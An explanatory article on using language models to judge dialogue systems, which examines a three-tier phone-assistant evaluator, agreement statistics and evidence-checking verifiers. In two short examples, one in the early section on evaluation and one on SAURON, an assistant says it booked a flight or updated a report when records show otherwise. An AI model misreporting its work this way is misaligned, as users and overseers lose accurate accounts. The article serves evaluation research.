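# Tiered LLM judges for dialogue systems: separate agents for correctness, cross-system consistency and user experience

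## How language models are used to judge conversations

A dialogue system is a computer program that holds a conversation with a person, in writing or in speech. Examples include customer-service chatbots, phone assistants and general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. Having people judge the quality of these conversations is slow and expensive, so developers now give much of this work to a separate large language model (LLM), called an LLM judge, which they prompt or train to score, label or compare the system's replies. Some evaluators split the judging among several model calls, each for a different question. *An Automated Multi-modal Evaluation Framework for Mobile Intelligent Assistants* (2025), by Wang, Kang and colleagues, uses three tiers, one each for correctness, consistency across systems and user experience.

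Dialogue systems come in overlapping kinds. *CompliBench* (2026) describes task-oriented systems as helping users complete a goal over several turns, often under rules the operator has set. Open-ended systems have no fixed goal, and the user may want to chat, complain or learn about a topic. Voice assistants can be either kind, but speech recognition can introduce additional errors.

Part of the evaluation of a task-oriented system can be done without an LLM judge. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript of a conversation from its outcome. An assistant may say it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation, and a short program can check the database. *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026), a benchmark for multi-turn chat, describes this kind of check as precise but limited to closed domains. Most replies leave no record to check,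 and even when the reservation exists, the customer may have found the conversation frustrating.

In a hypothetical example, a shop allows returns for 30 days, and a customer asks two assistants how long she has to send back a pair of shoes. Assistant A warmly promises her 60 days, while Assistant B curtly says 30. A useful evaluator has to notice both the accuracy and the tone of each reply.

### Why counting shared words fails

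Before LLM judges, researchers mostly borrowed automatic metrics for dialogue from machine translation and summarisation. BLEU, the best known, measures the share of a reply's words and short word sequences that also appear in a human-written reference reply, and penalises replies shorter than the reference. ROUGE measures the share of the reference's words and sequences that appear in the reply. Both rest on the assumption that a good reply is worded like the reference.

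A good translation usually shares words with the reference translation, but a good reply in conversation often shares few or none with the reference reply. In *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) give an example in which a speaker suggests going to see a movie. The reference reply turns the idea down and asks for something active, while a model's reply accepts and mentions a new film about Turing. Both are sensible, but they share no words, so the model's reply gets a BLEU score of 0.

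Liu and colleagues then collected human ratings of replies and correlated them with the automatic scores. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores put the replies in the same order, and 0 means that they are unrelated. On Twitter conversations, the best metric, a version of BLEU that counts single words and word pairs, reached 0.36. On technical-support conversations about the Ubuntu operating system, no metric had a correlation distinguishable from zero. When the researchers divided the human raters into two random groups, the groups' scores correlated at about 0.95, so unreliable ratings do not explain the low correlations. *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2022) later reported a correlation of −0.88 between BLEU and human ratings, which means that higher overlap went with lower ratings.

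The returns case shows the opposite fault. Suppose the reference is "You have 30 days to return them", and assistant A's promise, without its friendly wording, is "You have 60 days to return them". Six of the seven words match. If BLEU counts only single words, it gives the number of days no more weight than "them", so the false sentence scores 0.86. B's "30 days" scores 0.08 because BLEU penalizes short answers.

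### What an LLM judge takes in and returns

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) represents the basic LLM judge as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the thing under evaluation, such as a reply or a whole conversation, C is the context the evaluator supplies, and ŷ is the verdict. The context may include a rubric (the written criteria and scale), a reference answer, worked examples or company documents. This basic judge has only x, C and what it learned in training. If C leaves out the shop's returns policy, the input doesn't show whether 30 or 60 days is right, and assistant A's reply may well look better.

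An LLM judge usually gives its verdict in one of two forms. In pointwise scoring, the judge grades one reply by itself. A template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the judge the question and the response, and asks for step-by-step reasoning followed by a single whole number from 1 to 10 that covers "helpfulness, accuracy, and clarity" together. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two replies to the same question and picks the better one, or a tie if the evaluator allows ties. Either form can include a reference answer, which the guide recommends for factual questions where the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable.

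A judge can also compare entire conversations. The prompt in *RankJudge* (2026), a generator of test cases for judges, presents two conversations about the same reference material. The judge must decide which assistant did better overall and classify the flaw in the worse conversation under one of seven headings. The prompt instructs the judge to count evasion, disorganisation or an unnecessary refusal as much as a factual mistake, though another evaluator could reasonably weigh them differently. In the shop example, treating all flaws as equal would give the judge no clear reason to prefer B's curt but correct reply to A's friendly but incorrect one.

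### Quality dimensions, and what one score hides

Researchers who rate conversations have proposed many dimensions of quality. Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation*, list the main ones for open-ended talk:

- coherence, whether a reply fits what came before and makes sense
- engagement, whether it keeps the user interested
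- informativeness and specificity, whether it has relevant content fitted to this context
- consistency, whether the system avoids contradicting itself
- factual correctness

The criteria for judging conversations include fluency, personality and memory over many turns. For task-oriented systems, they also include whether the user achieved their goal and how many turns it took.

*Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (Kumar M, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline at the American retailer Lowe's that scores about 50,000 chatbot records a day. The paper notes that a reply can be factually correct but unhelpful to the customer, or fluent but wrong about the store or product. The pipeline therefore scores truthfulness, clarity, helpfulness and tone separately.

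A single total score hides which parts of a conversation went wrong. *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that use software tools, gives each conversation five scores between 0 and 1 and adds them with fixed weights: 0.30 for correctness, 0.20 each for consistency with the tool outputs, relevance and efficiency, and 0.10 for adaptability. A conversation that ends in a wrong answer (0) and is half consistent with the tool outputs (0.5), but is otherwise perfect, would total 0.60. So would a conversation with full marks for correctness and consistency, 0.25 each for relevance and efficiency, and 0 for adaptability. A developer who saw only the totals could not tell that the first assistant needs to get its facts right, while the second needs to be more relevant and efficient.

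A judge can also look decent on the overall score but be useless on particular dimensions. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which students talked with chatbots for about 15 turns and then filled in a survey covering ten dimensions. The organisers' own entry was one small language model that scored all ten from a single prompt. On 120 test conversations, its correlation with the students was 0.38 for the overall rating and 0.39 for non-repetition, but −0.11 for trust and −0.10 for skill. The rules allowed only models with fewer than 13 billion parameters, so these low numbers are a poor guide to what today's strongest models can do. The rubric was also part of the problem, because the prompt defined both "skill" and "talent" as "providing accurate and relevant information", which gave the judge no way to tell them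 apart.

### Four designs

The simplest design is a holistic judge, which returns one overall verdict in one call. In the shop example, the judge reads the question, the reply and perhaps the policy, and might give assistant A a 7.

The second design judges each criterion in a separate call, so one call checks whether the reply matches the policy and another checks its tone. *ToolTurns* uses five such calls per conversation. Anthropic also recommends an isolated judge for each criterion. In its sample set-up for a refund conversation, ordinary programs check that the refund went through and that the assistant verified the customer's identity first, and a language model grades the assistant's empathy and the clarity of its explanation.

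The argument for separation rests on the halo effect, the tendency of raters who like one thing about a person or text to score everything else higher. A's warmth might raise its score for accuracy. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, cite evidence of this effect in human ratings going back to 1920, and of related effects in LLM judges. They also test an intermediate form, in which one call reads the whole rubric but returns a verdict for each criterion. They call this holistic too, although a strictly holistic judge gives only one verdict.

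In a panel, several judges, often different models, answer the same question without seeing one another's answers, and the evaluator averages their scores or takes a vote. Evaluators hope that the judges' errors differ enough to cancel out. A panel of holistic judges still produces only an overall score. It may give assistant A a steadier 7, but that score doesn't show that the promise was false.

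In a debate, by contrast, the judges see one another's output. *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025) describes a protocol called CourtEval, which borrows its roles from a courtroom. A grader gives an initial score, a critic argues against it, a defender argues for the original reply, and the grader then revises the score after considering both arguments. If the critic points out that 60 days contradicts the policy, the grader can adjust the score accordingly.

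Evaluators can combine these designs and add personas to any of them, for example by telling one call that it is a strict critic and the next that it is an ordinary customer. It is easy to mistake these different personas for different methods. Under a test proposed by You et al., an agentic judge must have at least one step that obtains evidence, verifies a specific claim or constraint, or reassesses a judgement using the findings or reasons from another step. A later step must then use the result.

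Averaging 1-to-10 scores of assistant A from three calls with different personas fails the test, because all three calls do the same task. A fixed sequence that looks up the returns policy, compares the number of days and passes the result to a final judge meets the test, even though no step has a persona. A critique followed by a revision also meets it. Separate criteria may or may not meet it. You et al. require an identifiable proposition, constraint or comparison, and say that another generic dimension score is not enough. "Does the stated period match the policy?" therefore qualifies, while "Rate the engagement from 1 to 5" probably does not, although it may still be worth asking.

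The test classifies evaluators but does not rank them. On three public benchmarks, You and colleagues found no uniform advantage for agentic judges over ordinary ones. On JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, the best agentic judge scored 66.7% and the best ordinary one 67.7%. But judging fixed pairs of answers seldom requires outside evidence, so the comparison applies only partly to a case like the shop's, where the verdict depends on a lookup.

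### Measuring agreement with people

Researchers usually validate a judge, whatever its design, by comparing its verdicts with those of human raters. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items to which both give the same label. But two raters will often agree by chance, and more often when one label is common.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

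Chance agreement is what two raters would reach if each handed out labels at random, in the proportions that he or she actually used. Suppose a human and a judge both label replies as acceptable or unacceptable, and agree on 85% of them. If each splits the labels evenly, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. If each calls 80% of the replies acceptable, chance agreement rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and kappa falls to 0.17 / 0.32 = 0.53. With 200 replies the counts look like this:

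| | Labels split 50/50 | Labels split 80/20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both say acceptable | 85 | 145 |
| Both say unacceptable | 85 | 25 |
| They disagree | 30 | 30 |
| Observed agreement | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.53 |

The lower kappa reflects a real difference in how often the judge catches replies that the human rejected. It catches 85 of 100 in the first column and 25 of 40 in the second. The rejected replies are usually the ones an evaluator cares about.

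*Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 LLM judges on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions with human preferences between answers, and found that raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points. The judge with the highest kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 85% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.51.

Kappa is unstable when nearly all items get the same label, because chance agreement then comes close to observed agreement. This problem, known as the kappa paradox, arose in *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal texts. If two raters each call 95% of replies acceptable and agree on 90%, for example, kappa is −0.05. For this reason, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside the corrected figures, which seems sensible.

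Published kappas for agreement between LLM judges and humans on conversations vary widely, and the variation seems to depend largely on what the judge is asked. In *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a benchmark for spoken dialogue systems, six judges graded replies against rubrics written for each item and reached kappas of 0.77 to 0.87 with human graders. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) had three models check chatbot replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. Their overall kappas with the human consensus were 0.56, 0.68 and 0.75, but kappas on single criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

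Broad ratings of whole conversations are harder. On one such set, Rao and Callison-Burch measured agreement with weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. Four automated judges averaged 0.35 against the human labels and 0.61 against one another. The human raters, each compared with the average of the others, reached only 0.29, so the judges' 0.35 is less poor than it looks. The 0.29 is a point of comparison rather than an upper limit, because the labels used to test the judges averaged one more rating.

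For numerical scores, researchers often report Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores match in rank order, from 1 (same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (reversed order). The result depends heavily on what is ranked. In *CIRCLED* (2026), a dataset of image-search dialogues, an LLM judge and human annotators had a Spearman correlation of 0.65 on individual sessions, but 1.00 on the average scores of the four sources that the sessions came from. Averaging removes a lot of noise, but four sources have only 24 possible orders, so a judge that guessed would get a perfect correlation about one time in 24.

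Because Spearman correlation uses only the order, it also misses a judge that consistently rates too low or too high. Root-mean-square error catches this. It is the square root of the average squared difference between the judge's ratings and the human ratings, so it is measured in points on the rating scale and gives large misses more weight than small ones. If people give three replies 5, 4 and 2 and the judge gives them 4, 3 and 1, the Spearman correlation is 1 and the root-mean-square error is one point. On six of the seven graded datasets that Rao and Callison-Burch used, every LLM judge gave lower scores on average than the human raters did. This matters little to a shop that only wants to know which of two assistants is better, but a shop that raises an alarm whenever satisfaction drops below 3 would get many false alarms.

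## A three-tier judge for phone assistants

In October 2025, Wang and colleagues at Nankai University in Tianjin and at the AI lab of the phone maker vivo published their framework for evaluating the assistants on Chinese smartphones. It appeared in the companion proceedings of the computing conference UbiComp. They write that most evaluation of such assistants relies on experts, who often disagree about subjective qualities such as naturalness.

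### From speech and images to text

All three tiers take only text as input, so the framework first converts any other input to text. A speech recognition model transcribes what the user said, and another component describes each image, labeling its content and noting its most prominent regions. The framework then combines the transcript, the image descriptions and the earlier turns of the conversation, kept in order, into structured paragraphs for the judge.

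Converting speech and images to text lets a text-only model act as the judge, but it loses information. Suppose a customer photographs a shoe with a split sole and asks whether she can still return it. If the image description is only "shoe, box, receipt", the judge can't tell that an assistant has ignored the damage. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that text fails to capture how speech, images and writing relate to one another, including their timing. They don't report agreement separately for text, voice and image inputs, so it is hard to know how much the loss matters. Text was the most common input in their data, which probably limits the effect on the overall figures.

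### The three agents

An agent here is a language model with a particular prompt, and in each experiment one model plays all three roles.

The interaction evaluation agent handles correctness. It reads one reply at a time and judges how well the reply matches what the user wanted, using a prompt that changes with the type of task. It returns scores on several dimensions, which the paper does not list, and a label from a four-level scale of content quality:

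| Level | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Semantic collapse | The assistant fails both to understand and to answer |
| 1 | Key omission | The reply is coherent but does not cover the key information accurately |
| 2 | Key completion | The reply answers the core of the question accurately and clearly |
| 3 | Informative excellence | The reply is correct, complete and well written |

The scale doesn't measure only correctness, because the top level also requires good writing. In the shop example, assistant B's curt "30 days" would probably get a 2. Assistant A's friendly promise of 60 days belongs at level 1, but without the returns policy the agent might well give it a 3. Wang and colleagues do not mention reference answers or any way for the agent to look things up.

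The semantic verification agent receives the user's input and the replies from two systems, with the instruction "Compare responses for consistency in task completion and semantic relevance." It returns whether the replies are consistent, which system is better (or that they are equivalent), and labels for errors such as omitted information or factual mistakes. This agent could be useful even without the returns policy. Since 30 and 60 days can't both be right, it should report an inconsistency, and a developer would know that at least one of the assistants needs fixing. The agent would still need the policy to determine which one.

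The experience decision agent models what a user would prefer. With one prompt, it rates user satisfaction with a single reply as "highly satisfied", "satisfied" or "unsatisfied", and gives the main causes and a written explanation. With another, it compares two replies for naturalness and focus. Assistant A could easily win this comparison.

The semantic verification agent and the experience decision agent can therefore each return a verdict on which assistant is better, and these verdicts may conflict. Wang and colleagues give no rule for settling conflicts or for combining the three tiers' results into a final label. *Higher Satisfaction, Lower Cost* (2025), a technical report on the customer-service systems of the Chinese company Meituan, is more explicit about a similar design. Specialised agents score each reply in parallel, a routing stage aggregates their results, and a stronger "Expert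 Adjudicator" model decides the ambiguous cases.

The paper also leaves unclear how far the tiers depend on one another. Wang and colleagues describe them as layers and write that semantic verification builds on the interaction evaluation, but none of the prompt functions in the paper takes another agent's output as input. In the experiments, the framework activates agents according to the type of task, and it produces different outputs for samples with one reply than for samples with two. The design may be closer to three separate judges than to a pipeline. If so, it would fail the test that You and colleagues propose for agentic judges, because no later step uses an earlier result.

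### Data and tuning

The team wrote 326 question-and-answer pairs based on product documentation, help pages and 137 questionnaire responses about how people use their assistants. Language models then generated multi-turn variants with the same meaning, and volunteers adjusted the wording to sound more like real users. The final dataset has 3,158 samples, nearly ten for each original pair, and ranges from simple factual questions to multi-step tasks.

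Two people labelled each sample independently, and an arbitrator settled any disagreement. The annotators included both specialists in human-computer interaction and language processing and volunteers who often use assistants.

The team gave the inputs to eight assistants, five from phone makers (vivo, OPPO, Xiaomi, Huawei and Honor) and three from internet companies' apps (Doubao, Tencent Yuanbao and DeepSeek Chat). Each assistant received the same input within the same time window, from identical accounts and device settings, and the team recorded the replies unedited.

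Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba with about 8 billion parameters, on 2,558 annotated samples. In supervised fine-tuning, a model trains further on examples with known answers, in this case the human labels. The training minimises a loss, a number that grows as the model's predictions move away from those labels:

L = α · L_content + β · L_consistency + γ · L_experience

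The three terms measure the model's errors on content quality, consistency between systems and user satisfaction. The weights α, β and γ determine how much each kind of error counts. If γ were much larger than α, training would do more to reduce errors on satisfaction than on content. The paper doesn't report the weights or compare different choices, so other researchers can't reproduce the training exactly or tell whether the tuned model's weaker results on satisfaction come partly from a low γ.

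### Agreement with the human labels

Wang and colleagues tested four judges: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Moonshot-v1-8k from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Qwen3-8B before and after tuning. For each tier, they report the percentage of cases in which each judge agreed with the human label.

| Judge | Interaction evaluation | Semantic verification | Experience decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.95% | 85.19% | 57.78% |
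| Qwen3-8B, tuned | 89.60% | 78.41% | 54.44% |
| Qwen3-8B, untuned | 71.88% | 65.24% | 47.56% |
| Moonshot-v1-8k | 78.95% | 72.01% | 53.33% |

GPT-4o, which served as a reference model, achieved the 92.95%, 85.19% and 57.78% that the paper's list of contributions gives as the framework's results. Readers could easily attribute these figures to the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, because the abstract presents its fine-tuning as the source of the framework's agreement with experts. The conclusion cites the tuned model's 89.6%.

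Tuning raised Qwen3-8B's agreement by 18 percentage points on interaction evaluation, 13 on semantic verification and 7 on experience. The untuned model labelled too many replies "informative excellence" and often rated two systems as equal when comparing them. Wang and colleagues report that tuning largely fixed the overrating. The tuned model comes within about 3 points of GPT-4o on interaction evaluation and is much cheaper to run, which would make it attractive to a company that has to judge many thousands of replies.

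Some of the gain could be an artefact of the dataset, though. The paper does not describe how the team split the samples, so variants of the same original question may have ended up in both the training and test data. The tuned model would then have already seen near-copies of some test items. Keeping all variants of a question on one side of the split would have ruled this out.

Every judge did worst on user experience. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of modelling tone, emotional resonance and style. They also found that many of the models overlooked redundancy, long-windedness and drift from the topic in semantic verification.

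The paper also gives each assistant an average score on six kinds of task, apparently out of 100. The internet companies' apps did better on study questions, where Doubao scored 94.82 and the phone makers' assistants scored between 81 and 86. The phone makers' assistants did better at controlling the device, scoring 78 to 82 while the apps scored 67 to 72. These patterns are plausible, because a phone maker can give its own assistant deeper access to the phone. But the paper does not specify whether people or a model produced the scores, or how four-level labels were converted to points. vivo's assistant came first among the five phone makers in all six categories, though in one it led by only 0.04 points. Two of the paper's authors work for vivo, so an independent check of this ranking would be useful.

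### Why the three percentages are not comparable

GPT-4o's percentages can't be compared directly across tiers, because the tiers use different numbers of labels. A judge that guesses at random will agree with people about half the time if there are two equally common labels, but only a quarter of the time if there are four. So GPT-4o's slightly lower percentage for comparing systems and much lower percentage for judging experience don't by themselves show that it is worse at those tasks than at judging correctness.

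A simple correction, which *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) uses for an automated judge of legal simulations, takes chance agreement to be 1/k for k labels:

corrected agreement = (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Here p is the raw agreement. The result is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect agreement, as with kappa, but the calculation doesn't require the frequency of each label. Wang and colleagues don't report those frequencies, so this version is the best available.

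Applying it requires guessing which output each percentage refers to. The natural choice for interaction evaluation is the four-level content label, and for experience the three satisfaction labels. Semantic verification could mean the consistency verdict, which has two values, or the choice of the better system, which has three, so the table gives both.

| Judge | Interaction (4 labels) | Semantic (if 2 labels) | Semantic (if 3 labels) | Experience (3 labels) |
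|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-8B, tuned | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-8B, untuned | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Moonshot-v1-8k | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.30 |

The correction can remove a large gap in raw agreement or create one between equal percentages. Untuned Qwen3-8B had raw agreement of 65% on semantic verification, and Moonshot had 53% on experience, but both figures become 0.30 if the semantic verdict has two labels. Under the same assumption, untuned Qwen3-8B's raw agreement of about 72% on interaction evaluation becomes 0.63, while Moonshot's raw agreement of about 72% on semantic verification becomes 0.44.

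For GPT-4o, the correction does not change the order of the tiers, and experience is still clearly the weakest. The corrected experience value of 0.37 would be the same if the 57.78% referred instead to the experience agent's comparison of two replies with ties allowed, because that also has three possible outcomes. *Reading Between The Lines* treats 0.70 as strong agreement and does not rely on anything below 0.60 as validated evidence for its main claims. These thresholds are a convention, but by that standard GPT-4o would pass on interaction evaluation and (barely, if there are two labels) on semantic verification, and every judge would fail on experience.

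The treatment of ties also affects agreement figures. In *Reliability without Validity*, GPT-4o had 83% raw agreement with people on MT-Bench but a kappa of only 0.45. Correcting for chance among three equally common labels would give 0.75 by the formula above, so chance alone can't explain the drop. The raw figure leaves out items that people called ties, which probably explains much of the difference. Wang and colleagues don't explain how they counted "equivalent" verdicts. If they excluded those verdicts, the 85.19% for semantic verification would look better than it should.

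The experience result could be weaker still, because real labels are rarely equally common. If 58% of the human labels in the test were "satisfied", a program that returned "satisfied" for every reply would match GPT-4o's score. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested whether four LLM judges could predict which parts of personalised research reports their users had disliked. Each disliked output came with two liked ones, so always guessing "liked" would be right two times out of three. None of the four judges did better than that. Wang and colleagues would need to report the score from always guessing the most common label before we could say that their experience agent has learned anything about users.

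### How precise the figures are

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) points out that question-and-answer evaluations usually lack error bars, and Wang and colleagues don't give any either. They also don't report the size of their test set. An obvious guess is that it consists of the 600 samples that remain when one subtracts the 2,558 used for tuning from the total of 3,158. In that case the 95% margin of error on the experience figure would be

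1.96 × √(0.5778 × 0.4222 / 600) ≈ 0.040

or about 4 percentage points either way.

But the guess can't be quite right. Out of 600 samples, 346 agreements would be 57.67% and 347 would be 57.83%, so no whole number of agreements gives 57.78%. GPT-4o's other two figures don't fit 600 either. All four experience figures fit a test of 450 items, with 260 agreements for GPT-4o, 245 for the tuned Qwen3-8B, 240 for Moonshot and 214 for the untuned model. The margin would then be about 4.6 points.

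On this reading, GPT-4o's lead over the tuned model on experience amounts to 15 items, and the tuned model's lead over Moonshot to 5. If the scores are independent samples, a difference between two judges needs to be about 6.5 points to be statistically clear. GPT-4o's lead is only 3.3 points, while the 6.9-point improvement from tuning just exceeds that threshold. An item-by-item comparison could be more sensitive, because all the judges presumably saw the same items. But a judge that gets one variant of a question wrong will probably get other variants wrong too, so the 450 items may carry less information than 450 unrelated questions. The large differences on interaction evaluation, such as the 18 points from tuning, are much less likely to be noise.

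### Missing comparisons

Wang and colleagues did not test a single-judge baseline, which is the most important omission for anyone deciding whether to split up a judge. Their agreement table compares four models inside the same framework, so it can help someone choose a model. To find out whether the three tiers help, they would have needed to give GPT-4o one prompt covering everything and compare its labels with the same human labels. A single call might also have reached 93% on content quality. Ramnath, Mudgil and colleagues included this kind of baseline in *AMULET* (2025), a framework for judging long conversations, by running GPT-4o with a plain prompt on the same data as their more elaborate judges.

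The paper also doesn't report how often the human annotators agreed on each tier, though this would have been easy to calculate because two people labelled every sample before the arbitrator was involved. Agreement rates would especially help in interpreting the experience figure. If two annotators gave the same satisfaction label only 60% of the time, GPT-4o's 57.78% would be about as good as could be expected. If they agreed 90% of the time, the model would be missing a lot that people can see.

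Wang and colleagues also don't mention swapping the order of the two replies, even though semantic verification and part of the experience tier depend on comparing pairs. This is especially worrying for Qwen3-8B, because the untuned version had the strongest position bias of all 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity*. It favoured one position about 69% of the time, whereas an unbiased judge shown each pair in both orders would choose each position equally often. It was also extremely consistent from run to run, so repeating the test would not have exposed the problem. Tuning may or may not have reduced this bias, and finding out would require a test with the replies swapped.

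The paper also shows smaller signs of haste. Its reference list gives the wrong co-authors for three related frameworks: *AMULET*, *IntellAgent* (Levi and Kadar, 2025) and *TD-EVAL* (Acikgoz, Guo and colleagues, 2025). These mistakes don't affect the agreement rates, but together with the unexplained test size they are a reason to want someone else to check the results.

### Newer models and replication

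No follow-up or independent replication of the framework seems to have appeared by December 2026. An exact replication is no longer possible because Moonshot AI retired all its moonshot-v1 models on 31 August 2026, according to the changelog of Kimi, its developer platform. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but said in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* that the model would remain available to developers.

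The models are also old by now. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and Qwen3-8B in April 2025. *Reliability without Validity* compares them with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. On JudgeBench, which tests objective correctness, GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.31 and Qwen3-8B 0.29, while Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.88. On the human preferences in MT-Bench, their kappas were 0.45, 0.41 and 0.49, respectively. A current model would therefore probably be better at spotting factual errors in the interaction and semantic tiers. The experience tier is more like MT-Bench, so it may benefit less. This is uncertain because disagreement among the human raters could also be holding down the MT-Bench figures.

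The closest later work on voice assistants is *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, by Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026). They compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with human raters on the conversational quality and safety of telecom and retail conversations. The judges' reliability varied with the metric and the configuration, and the team recommends keeping people involved for metrics that depend on interpreting context. This is broadly in line with the weak user-experience results for phone assistants, but Singh and colleagues did not test the three-tier design.

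## Checking whether an answer is correct

As Wang and colleagues describe it, their interaction evaluation agent has no access to the shop's returns policy, so it has to judge replies mostly by how plausible they sound. Newer correctness judges break the task into smaller checks and make each one against evidence.

### From a reply to a verdict

The judge first lists the claims and actions in a reply. It then fetches the evidence that bears on each one, tests the claim against that evidence, and returns a label together with the evidence. In the returns example, the steps look like this:

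| Step | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The customer has 60 days | The customer has 30 days |
| Evidence | Returns policy: 30 days | Returns policy: 30 days |
| Test | 60 ≠ 30 | 30 = 30 |
| Label | Incorrect | Correct |

A's warmth does not affect the correctness verdict. If A had also written "I've opened a return for you", the judge would treat that as a second claim and look for the return in the shop's order database.

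*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes SAURON, which checks the work of personal-assistant agents against a list of criteria. A language model called the investigator searches the assistant's files and activity log with small queries. It submits each finding as a claim with the exact location of its source. A separate verifier then opens that location. If the claim is an exact value, ordinary code compares it with the stored one. If the claim needs interpretation, another model call sees only the claim and the cited passage, so the investigator's reasoning can't sway it. A final step accepts a verdict only if the verified claims support it, and stores a receipt that lists them.

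In one example, a user asks for an updated report on her savings and spending, and the assistant replies only that it has updated the report. One criterion requires the report's Amazon total to match the account data. SAURON finds $1,147 in the saved report and $1,832.48 in the data the assistant had retrieved, so the assistant fails that criterion.

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) spreads similar work over six language-model roles, which include extracting claims and reviewing evidence, while an ordinary program coordinates them.

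### Why the transcript is not enough

Suppose a second shop allows returns for 60 days, and its assistant has exactly the same conversation with a customer. The reply x in J(x, C) is the same for both shops, and so is the context C if it contains only the transcript and a general rubric. Apart from random variation, the judge must therefore give both replies the same verdict, and it will be wrong about one of them. A stronger model doesn't solve this unless it learned the shop's policy in training, and that version may be out of date. A judge that sees only the transcript can still catch some errors, such as A saying 60 days in one turn and 30 in the next.

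Sanayei and colleagues measured how much the missing evidence matters. They compared five verifiers on 100 personal-assistant tasks with 2,586 criteria that people had already labelled as met or unmet. All five used the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of criteria the verifier marked unmet that people also marked unmet) and recall (the share of truly unmet criteria that it found):

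F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Verifier | What it can inspect | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| SAURON | Final files and data, activity log | 0.96 |
| Gandalf | Final files and data | 0.92 |
| Archipelago | Changes to files and data | 0.92 |
| Autorubric | The assistant's reply only | 0.65 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Final files and data, activity log | 0.52 |

Autorubric's F1 for identifying unmet criteria was no higher than 0.70 with any of the eight models tested. For comparison, a program that marked every criterion unmet would have a precision of 0.30, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.46, because about 30% of the criteria were unmet.

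Agent-as-a-Judge does little better than that program, even though it can inspect everything SAURON can. It was designed for code-generation tasks, which may explain part of the result, but access to evidence isn't enough if the judge looks in the wrong places. SAURON's developers, most of them at Scale AI, ran this test on their own company's data, so its lead over Gandalf needs outside confirmation. The gap between Autorubric and the top three is more convincing because those three work in different ways. Checking evidence costs more, though, at about 12 cents per criterion for SAURON compared with about 3 cents for Autorubric.

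### Reference answers

One way to check an answer is to compare it with a reply that an expert has already written. *SkillForge* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for technical support at Alibaba Cloud. They replayed past tickets and compared a model's replies with those that human agents had sent.

Their judge receives a summary of the whole ticket, the conversation so far, the human's reply and the model's reply. It first extracts the core action from the human's reply, such as asking for a domain name or providing a link, and ignores greetings and closing remarks. It then labels the model's reply consistent, partially consistent or inconsistent, and gives a short reason. A different solution also counts as consistent if it solves the customer's problem in line with how the ticket ended. This method avoids the main weakness of BLEU, which is its reliance on shared words.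 For example, if the shoes arrived on 14 April, the judge can match B's "30 days" to a reference that gives 14 May as the deadline, although the two share no words.

A reference reply can also cover things that no database records, such as whether the assistant should have asked for a screenshot before suggesting a fix. But some of the prompt's rules have little to do with correctness. Under one of them, a reply is inconsistent if it reveals that an AI wrote it, so a developer can't assume every failure is a factual error.

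The team reports that the judge agreed with the consensus of two experts over 90% of the time. They don't say how large the sample was or how common each label was, so readers can't calculate kappa.

The references can also be wrong. Liu and colleagues found that human agents often gave different or even contradictory replies to similar tickets. Someone at the shoe shop may once have allowed a customer 60 days as a favour, or the policy may have changed since. A judge that relied on that old reply could mark B's correct answer as inconsistent.

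### The system's own records

A task-oriented system usually queries a database before it replies, and a judge can compare the reply with the result. Acikgoz and colleagues do this for each turn in TD-Eval, which also compares whole dialogues in pairs. The judge, GPT-4o by default, reads the user's message, the conversation so far, the database result and the reply. It scores the reply from 1 to 5 on each of three dimensions and justifies each score:

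- conversation cohesion, whether the reply fits what came before
- backend knowledge consistency, whether it agrees with the database result
- policy compliance, whether it follows the operator's rules, such as waiting for key information before making a reservation

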